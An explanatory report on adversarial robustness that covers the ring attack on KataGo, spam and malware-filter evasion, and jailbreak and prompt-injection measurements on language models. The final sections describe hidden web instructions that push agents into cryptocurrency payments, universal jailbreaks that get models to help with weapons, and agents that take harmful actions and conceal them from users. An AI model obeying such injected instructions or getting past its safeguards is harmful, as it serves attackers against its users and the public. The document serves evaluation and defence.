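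The approximation theorems guarantee that an accurate network exists when there is a gap between the categories, and that a robust one exists when the gap is wide enough. Suppose every cat picture is at least 4 units from every dog picture, and an opponent can move a picture by at most 1 unit. Let a picture's score be its distance to the nearest dog picture minus its distance to the nearest cat picture. After an attack, a cat picture is still at least 3 units from the nearest dog picture and at most 1 unit from the nearest cat picture, so its score is at least 2. By the same reasoning, an attacked dog picture scores at most −2. Because the score is a continuous function, some network stays within 1 of it for every picture, so its output has the correct sign after any permitted attack.

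Yao's first theorem, which has only a proof sketch, is about a function chosen at random from all those a large enough network can represent. Training doesn't produce functions at random, and Mingard found in experiments that it strongly favours simple ones. Yao concedes in a later passage that training is biased towards stable solutions.

The theorem also relies on a misreading of Hassler Whitney's work, according to which almost every smooth function has singularities densely packed throughout its domain. Whitney's theorem about typical smooth maps from one plane to another implies nearly the opposite. The singular points of these maps lie along curves, so most of the plane has none.

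Yao extends the argument from random functions to trained networks by arguing that real tasks must be catastrophic, because networks that perform them have adversarial examples. But a picture counts as an adversarial example only if the correct answer stays the same while the network's answer changes. Adversarial examples therefore show that the network is more sensitive than the task requires.

Yao treats every bend in a ReLU network as a catastrophe. Yet the 100-unit network for x² from the hinge construction has a bend every 0.01 between 0 and 1, and its output never changes more than twice as fast as its input. In one worked example with two inputs, Yao calculates that a safe network could have a complexity of at most about 0.00003, measured in units or parameters. A network with a single parameter that always returns the same number would exceed that limit, although no change to its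 input could affect its output.

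## How did human players beat superhuman Go programs?

Image classifiers don't see better than people overall, so their weak spots might only mean they aren't good enough yet. Go programs are a better test of that idea, because the best ones have been far stronger than any human for years. In 2022 researchers found a way to beat the strongest freely available program nearly every time, and an amateur player soon learned to do it without a computer's help.

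### KataGo and the ring

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling all of its liberties. A group with two separate holes inside it, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

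KataGo is an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019. Given a position, its neural network estimates the probability of each possible next move and the chance of winning. A search then explores possible continuations, using the network to choose which moves to try and to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of "visits" per move measures how much searching the program does. KataGo learned by self-play: it played games against itself and trained its network to predict the search's choice of move and the winner of each game.

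The weakness concerns groups that form a closed ring. Suppose KataGo's white stones surround a small black group, and Black then surrounds the white ring from the outside. If White does nothing, Black can fill the ring's last liberties and capture all of it, which usually decides the game. An amateur would notice the threat and capture the small black group first. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before it loses the ring.

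### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, discovered how to exploit this by training an attacker program. It started from random weights and played against a copy of KataGo with fixed weights. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. During its own search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game against a superhuman opponent, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo that did no searching. As it began to win, they moved it to stronger versions, and then let KataGo search more.

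The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points, which let the attacker end the game. This worked 99.9% of the time, but only when KataGo did little or no searching. The researchers blocked this attack with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a second attacker, which found the ring. The table shows the second attacker's results against KataGo without that rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games the attacker won |
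|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search made it harder to beat, although the last two percentages come from only 50 games each and could be off by ten points or more. But ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The search also relies on the same network that has the blind spot. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search uses few visits on it, and the capture may be too many moves away for those few to find.

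The attacker is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. The attacker predicted his moves as if he were KataGo, which put it at some disadvantage, but the researchers doubt that this changed the result. So a novice can beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals, much as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo is a clear exception to the pattern suggested by earlier theoretical work, in which such cycles become rarer among strong players of games like Go. Where that pattern holds, a program that keeps improving against itself should also become harder for everyone else to beat.

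### People use the method unaided

Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes him surrounding the program's stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board.

| Pelrine's opponent | Result |
|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo program and the strongest then available on the Go server KGS | Won 14 of 15 games |
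| JBXKata005 with a nine-stone head start | Won |
| KataGo at 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero at 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 games |

Pelrine captured the ring even in the game he lost to JBXKata005, which had enough points elsewhere to win. The nine-stone game is the most striking because a professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine. Other players have since used the method against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

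Pelrine also adapted to new opponents better than the attacker did. The attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But people worked out the method with the attacker's help. Training the attacker took as much computation as a single V100, a data-centre chip, could do in about 2,200 days, or six years. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited this weakness.

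### Why the network misjudges rings

Wu had noticed a few years earlier that Go programs often misjudge ring-shaped groups. He proposed an explanation in a forum discussion, *Ars Technica article about go*. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from nearby points, so information about a large group has to spread along it step by step. Wu suspects that the network learned to do something like starting anywhere in the group, following it in every direction, and adding up the liberties until it reaches the ends.

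The rule works for a group shaped like a line or a tree. But a ring has no ends, so the walk keeps going round and counts the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might seem to have 12 after two laps and 18 after three, so the network would rate a group in danger of capture as very strong.

Wu estimates that such a shortcut is right in over 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder rule. Marcus's number-copying networks also learned a wrong rule that fitted their training data.

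Good evidence suggests that the ring itself causes the error. In a discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reported that breaking the ring by editing the board removes the misjudgement across many positions, even if the inner group is still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that were identical except for one stone, which completed a ring. The activity was fairly similar at layer 25, but a few parts of layer 26 differed sharply. Those same parts changed when KataGo later trained on ring positions. These findings don't establish that the network literally counts laps, and Wu calls his account an oversimplification.

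Self-play explains why the error lasted. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, and both sides have the same blind spot, so neither learns to set the trap or avoid it. Rings also come in a huge number of varieties, depending on their size, whether they have an eye, whether the group inside is alive, and how many liberties each group has. Wu thinks self-play explores ordinary races to capture groups reasonably well, but that too little of this learning carries over to rings.

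### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix the weakness. The goal was a program that would not lose through blunders an ordinary player would avoid, and that could not be reliably beaten by an attacker trained with little computing. None of the defences achieved this. The table gives the main results, including those for the undefended network. Its last column compares the total computing used to produce the attacker with the total used to produce its target.

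| Target | Target's visits | Games the attacker won | Attacker's computing relative to target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more ring positions | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
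| The same network and attacker | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |
| The same network, against the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer-based program | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wu made the first defence in December 2022, when he began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This is a mild form of adversarial training. It stopped the original attacker, which eventually lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

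In 2024, a new attack again beat a network trained against the previous one. In February, Wu added positions to the training data from the attacker that had beaten the December 2023 network 65% of the time. That attacker won only 3% of its games against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that builds larger, oblong rings, and it won most of its games even when the network used 65,536 visits per move.

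They also found a "gift" attack, which doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents it from taking a stone back. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although that network plays at a superhuman level with only 64. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions were the same under every version of the repetition rule. His best guess is that it had learned to ignore the rule because the rule almost never matters. The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it much more easily than it corrects the weakness to rings.

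For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers nearly every time, given a moderate amount of search. But the ninth-round attacker, which KataGo had not trained against, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A new attacker, which had less training and had never met the intermediate versions of KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did protect against some attacks when KataGo searched more.

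To a person, the new rings hardly differ from the old ones, and anyone who knows how to stop one can stop them all. The network had to learn to stop them more or less separately. Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. If Wu's walking rule resulted from convolution, this change might have removed it. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play until it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

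The transformer had much less training than KataGo, and the attacker used more than four times as much computing in total as the transformer. But the attacker's further training alone took less computing than training the transformer. The researchers concluded that convolution did not cause the vulnerability and that self-play was a likely cause. They did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would withstand the attack.

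Pelrine also beat the defended programs. He found the transformer the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits. Against the December 2023 network, he copied the large-ring attack and won at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. An attack with a more intricate shape took him over 20 attempts at 512 visits.

### A favourable case for the defender

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because defence ought to be easier in Go than almost anywhere else. Go programs play far better than people. An attacker can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can alter thousands of pixel values. Playing well and resisting attack are also the same goal in Go, so robustness need not reduce ordinary performance as it does in image classification. The defenders also knew what the main attack looked like and could explain the remedy to a novice.

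Their failure is therefore strong evidence that skill far above human level doesn't make a program robust, but weaker evidence about how brittle other systems are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and self-play against a single opponent may be part of the reason. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better, but neither team tested this on Go.

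The attackers also had several advantages. Their target stayed fixed while they practised, and they could run its network on any position, though they could not see its weights. About 300 of the attacker's 600 visits per move were queries to that network. They also needed a lot of computing power, though usually a small fraction of what KataGo had used. A program that kept learning during the attack would be a harder target. But once an attack exists, other people can use it without any of these advantages, as Pelrine did against programs whose networks he could not query.

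No program has yet been shown to have fixed the weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and cut what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%. They measured this on positions from 24 recorded games against the original attacker. KataGo's first defence had also done well against that attacker, but then lost to a retrained one.

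In 2026 KataGo adopted transformers. The announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but doesn't mention rings. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train an attacker against the new networks, so it is unknown whether they still have the weakness.

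## How do deployed filters and detectors fare against people who gain by fooling them?

Spammers were getting past learned email filters nearly two decades before researchers beat KataGo. The most popular of those filters was naive Bayes, which is not a neural network. It counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, uses those counts to give each word a weight, and blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold.

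### Spam filtering as a game

In a simplified spam filter, a word twice as common in spam as in legitimate mail has a weight of +1, a word four times as common has +2, and so on. Words more common in legitimate mail have negative weights. Suppose the filter blocks any message that scores above 3, and spammers then start adding two harmless words to their messages.

| Word | Share of legitimate mail | Share of spam at first | Weight at first | Share of spam later | Weight after retraining |
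|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 1% | 16% | +4 | 16% | +4 |
| claim | 2% | 8% | +2 | 8% | +2 |
| meeting | 16% | 2% | −3 | 32% | +1 |
| Tuesday | 8% | 2% | −2 | 32% | +2 |

A message containing "prize" and "claim" scores 6, so the filter blocks it. With "meeting" and "Tuesday" added, it scores 1 and gets through. After developers retrain the filter on recent mail, the same message scores 9. But retraining also raises the score of a genuine message about a Tuesday meeting to discuss an insurance claim from −3 to 5, so the filter now blocks that too. If spammers then stop using "meeting" and "Tuesday", further retraining will make the weights of those words negative again, and adding them will again get spam through.

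In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues analysed spam filtering as a game between the sender and the filter's owner. The sender loses something with each change to a message, and the owner loses something with each mistake, and loses more when the filter blocks genuine mail. The researchers built a filter that checks whether an innocent-looking message could be a typical spam message in disguise, and tested it on 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list.

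| What the sender could do | Spam the ordinary filter missed | Spam the new filter missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words made the ordinary filter useless, but the new one did as well as if nobody had attacked. When the two sides kept taking turns, the game never settled, and the same words went in and out of use, as in the example above.

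These results assume that the sender knows everything about the original filter but doesn't realise that its owner has changed it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, considered that unrealistic and studied senders who have to guess or experiment. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, then measured how many extra words it took to get half of the blocked spam delivered. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already using them. Educated guesses from public word lists worked better, and with the best lists it took 112 words to get past naive Bayes and 149 to get past the other filter. A sender who could run test messages through the filters needed only 29 and 9 words, respectively.

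The filter that could be fooled with nine words was the more accurate of the two in ordinary use, missing 31% less spam. It relied more heavily on a few very informative words, which a sender could find by testing. As with image classifiers, accuracy on ordinary inputs did not reliably predict robustness.

The attacks based on testing made the filters block between 63% and 99.9% less spam. After retraining on disguised messages, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attacks. Lowd and Meek knew of no other effective remedy, and retraining works only if developers can do it faster than spammers find new words.

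Retraining also gives opponents a way to influence the filter. In experiments from 2008, Nelson and others found that someone who controls 1% of the training messages can make a spam filter unusable by causing it to block ordinary mail. One of the two defences they tested greatly reduced the damage.

### The same trick in 2026

Spammers still pad their messages with harmless words, though they now often hide the padding from the reader. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports that real senders used hidden text increasingly often over more than a year of monitoring, up to July 2025. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes over a million such messages since April in one family of shopping scams, designed to confuse both AI-based and older filters. Barracuda sells email security, and its figure counts the messages it detected, so we can't tell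 from it how many got through elsewhere.

Filters nevertheless stop most spam. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. At that rate, up to about 10,000 spam messages a minute, or 14 million a day, would still get through. The true number could be higher, since Google can count only the misses that somebody notices.

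### Malware and phishing

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Gmail's malware scanner. Thoroughly scanning every attachment would take too long, so after a quick check for known malware, a neural network called Magika helps identify each file's type and send it to a specialised scanner. The researchers tried to get malicious files sent to the wrong scanner. Google had published Magika's weights and used the same ones in Gmail, so the researchers could calculate gradients as they would to attack an image classifier.

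Researchers fooled Magika, Google's file-type detector, 90% of the time on seven common file types by changing at most 13 bytes, and the files still worked. With Google's permission, they also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, though Gmail's other checks meant this worked only under certain conditions.

Keeping the weights secret gave only partial protection. When the researchers attacked a copy of Magika with the same design but different weights, they succeeded 35% of the time by changing ten bytes, and practising on several substitute networks raised the rate considerably. They then developed a stronger defence, which Google now uses. An attacker with ample resources succeeds against it 20% of the time by changing 50 bytes.

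This was a laboratory attack, and real offenders seem to use such methods very rarely. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system was unsure about some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small sample of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades. They acknowledge that they can't prove that no attacker uses gradients.

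*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this conclusion for systems that watch computer networks for intruders. Intruders can't see such a system's weights or send it test queries, and they can't alter network traffic as freely as pixels. Nasr and colleagues give a more general reason, that calculating gradients is seldom the easiest way for attackers to get what they want. Even in a 2021 competition to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field.

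Simple changes can be enough to fool a detector. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven published detectors on 451,000 real phishing pages. Performance was 20.7% lower than on the tidier collections researchers normally use. Some attackers had changed only a logo's colour or lettering. Part of the drop, though, came from companies redesigning their logos and websites, which left the detectors' reference pictures out of date.

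A phishing page that gets past a detector works only if it also fools a person. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Most participants recognised some of the pages as fakes, but the most convincing pages deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts.

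### Advertising, fraud and faces

Moderating advertisements is a similar contest. heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025* reports that Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads that year and closed 24.9 million advertiser accounts. Google says it now stops over 99% of the ads that break its rules before anyone sees them. Besides an ad's wording, it looks at the age of the account and the pattern of the campaign, which are harder for an offender to change.

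Dalvi and colleagues describe the same history in fraud detection, where offenders learn to avoid whatever gave them away before. Independent error rates are hard to obtain for systems that companies keep private. Apruzzese and colleagues note that researchers can rarely find a working system open to testing.

Communications of the ACM describes a demonstration in which researchers added pictures of Wonder Woman in distinctive glasses to the training data of a system for recognising people. The trained system could then mistake anyone wearing such glasses for Wonder Woman. The attack requires access to the training data, which an ordinary impostor is unlikely to have.

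### Road signs and lane markings

Many cars use a camera and a neural network to read road signs, and researchers have designed stickers that make such networks miss a sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested these stickers on four commercial car models. Manufacturers keep their networks secret, so the team designed the stickers using public networks.

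The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 tested combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute network, and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Part of the explanation is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. Suppose the camera has 20 independent chances to read a sign, and a sticker hides the sign 90% of the time. The sticker has to work all 20 times, which happens on about 12% of approaches. But the same memory makes it easier to fool a car with a fake sign, because one detection is enough. With the same 20 chances, a fake sign that is detected 10% of the time would be detected at least once on about 88% of approaches.

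More recent tests have mostly used research systems. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used photographs, taken from four distances, of a real speed-limit sign with printed strips on it. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and specially trained versions did so in 12. The strips were not redesigned to fool the specially trained versions, so their score may be too favourable.

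Patterns on the road surface have also made an automated system leave its lane before a driver could react, in experiments cited by *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026). The same paper cites attacks that fooled one component more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects over time and plans ahead. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) used a simulator because real crashes would be too dangerous, and noted that nobody had yet tried some known attacks on commercial systems.

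All of these attacks were experiments. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks on learned systems and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, and that it was unclear who else would want to. For example, someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can take it down. The lack of an obvious motive makes widespread attacks less likely, but a car is still vulnerable to the rare person with a reason to attack it.

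### Why beatable systems stay in service

A filter can make spam unprofitable without blocking all of it. Suppose a spammer pays $500 to send 10 million messages and earns $50 from one in every 100,000 delivered. Developing a new trick that gets half the messages past the filter costs another $1,000.

| Situation | Messages delivered | Income | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 million | $5,000 | $500 | $4,500 |
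| Filter blocks 99% | 100,000 | $50 | $500 | −$450 |
| New trick works throughout | 5 million | $2,500 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Retraining stops the trick after a tenth of the messages | 590,000 | $295 | $1,500 | −$1,205 |

In the last row, the spammer beats the filter but still loses money, so speed matters a great deal to the defender. In 2024 Google added a language model to Gmail that blocks 20% more spam and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports a day, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024).

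Limits on testing make attacks even harder. Lowd and Meek's best word lists took more than 60,000 test messages to find. That effort is reasonable for a spammer who plans to send 10 million messages, but not if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. If a provider closed each account after 100 suspicious messages, the spammer would need over 600 accounts just to run the tests. The researchers who attacked KataGo, by contrast, could query a fixed copy of its network as often as they liked.

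Companies also hide how their systems work. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes attacks that require a network's weights as unrealistic against most deployed systems, because the owners guard the weights closely. Magika was an exception, though publishing it also let outsiders find the weakness and help fix it.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's spam detection combines secrecy with several layers of defence. The first layers stop attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the verdict is delayed and depends on several layers, a spammer learns little from each failure. If three layers each independently missed a tenth of attacks, one attack in a thousand would get past them all. Real layers tend to share some weaknesses, so the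 benefit is smaller.

People handle some of the cases that the software can't decide. The phishing detector in the study by Draganovic and colleagues blocks a page when its confidence is high and sends doubtful ones to human analysts, whose verdicts become training data. Blocking all the doubtful pages instead would block more genuine websites.

These defences work best against offenders who must succeed many times to profit. They give less protection when a single success is worth a great deal, as when one malicious attachment gives an attacker access to a company's network. Attacks are also getting easier to vary. Barracuda reports that spammers can use generative AI to produce many versions of hidden text, which leaves fewer repeated words for a retrained filter to catch.

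## How well do language models hold up when people try to break them?

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is any way of getting past these safeguards, for instance by talking the model out of a refusal. In a prompt injection, an opponent other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a file. The attack succeeds if the model follows them.

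Prompt injection mainly threatens agents, which are language models that use tools to act on someone's behalf. An agent receives the user's request and the contents of an email as one stretch of text, and has to work out which parts are instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites exploiting this with hidden text meant to trick agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

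Researchers usually limit attacks on image classifiers to small changes to the image, which lets them define robust accuracy precisely. Someone attacking a language model can write almost anything, so researchers instead measure how much work it takes to break the model.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the success rate per attempt, where an attempt may be one message or a whole conversation. Another is the share of harmful tasks on which at least one of many attempts succeeds. Researchers also record how many hours an expert needs to break a model, or estimate how much money an attacker would have to spend. Studies of time and cost usually look for a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests and can be reused.

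A low success rate per attempt can understate the risk from repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 11.4% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

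Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse the same words again. In December 2026 Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, published a safety test of 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one to every model five times. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, and complied at least once in five tries with 28.8% of requests. The worst model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. If its runs had been independent, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of requests, but it did so with 68.3%.

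Different measures can rank models differently, partly because some count success per attempt and others count success over many attempts. Suppose model A always complies with 2% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. Model B complies half as often per attempt. But an attacker with one particular request and 100 attempts has a 2% chance of success against model A and a 63% chance against model B.

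Results also depend on who is attacking. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute says breaking models looks very easy on social media but can look very hard in companies' papers.

### Public contests

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the security company Gray Swan held a red-teaming contest, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses before real opponents do. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports more than 62,000 successes against 22 models, or about 3.4% of attempts. Hidden instructions worked nearly five times as often as direct requests.

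When the organisers replayed a selection of the contest's attacks, most models broke on nearly every task within ten tries. Two of these models had not been in the contest. The 3.4% average includes failed attempts by people still looking for a method, so it is a poor measure of the danger from an attacker who already has one.

A later contest dealt only with hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

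Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts to break Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but the model failed at least once in 13 of the 37 main scenarios (35%). There were about 320 attempts per scenario. If each had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the model would have failed at least once in about 80% of the scenarios, so its failures were concentrated in certain ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

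The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, also worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. But none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

These conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation before planting their instructions. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, but note that an agent may read thousands of outside documents a day.

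Gray Swan relaunched its contests in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages in a round that ended on 27 November, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. About a quarter of the participants broke at least one model. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Comparing the 2.8% with the 3.4% of 2025 doesn't show how much models improved, because the tasks were different and the earlier contest counted conversations rather than messages.

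### Hours of expert work

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute also attack models, in partnership with leading companies. By December 2025 they had found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

At least some systems were getting harder to break. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, by testing whether they could be made to help with biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier model in ten minutes with an already public method. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

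Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other systems, even very recent ones. Progress was also slower outside biology. Some safeguards cover only one kind of misuse, and harmful requests are easier to block without inconveniencing other users when few legitimate requests resemble them.

In spring 2026 the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

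### FAR.AI's price list

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, estimated the cost of breaking each of four leading models. Two of the researchers, Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, had also worked on the attacks against KataGo. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks by combining known components, mostly from public sources. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

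| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

In the two models that broke, the experts were much better at exploiting the areas where random combinations already did well, but they didn't uncover new kinds of weakness. Newer versions were not always more robust. Grok 4.5 resisted all the biological attacks, unlike Grok 4.3, but was at least as vulnerable in the other four areas.

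The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, because failing to find a working combination doesn't prove that none exists. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that the prices are for an attacker using FAR.AI's own software, and that the test covers only a sample of known attacks.

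GPT-5.5 withstood FAR.AI's attacks, though the UK AI Security Institute had broken it in six hours. The institute also found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. These results are compatible because FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, while the institute's experts look for new methods. A specialist can therefore take less than a day to break a model that is hard to break with known tools.

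At the other extreme is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model's built-in safeguards failed 98–100% of the time under attack, on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

### Rankings in late 2026

Gray Swan tests new models against attacks it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Its tracker gives the chance that a single attempt will get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. These are the results for three models from November 2026.

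| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The tracker also covers how agents behave. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in this area. But these models differ widely. In Arena's test, Inkling 2 Small complied in only 3.6% of runs, less than a tenth of the rate for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

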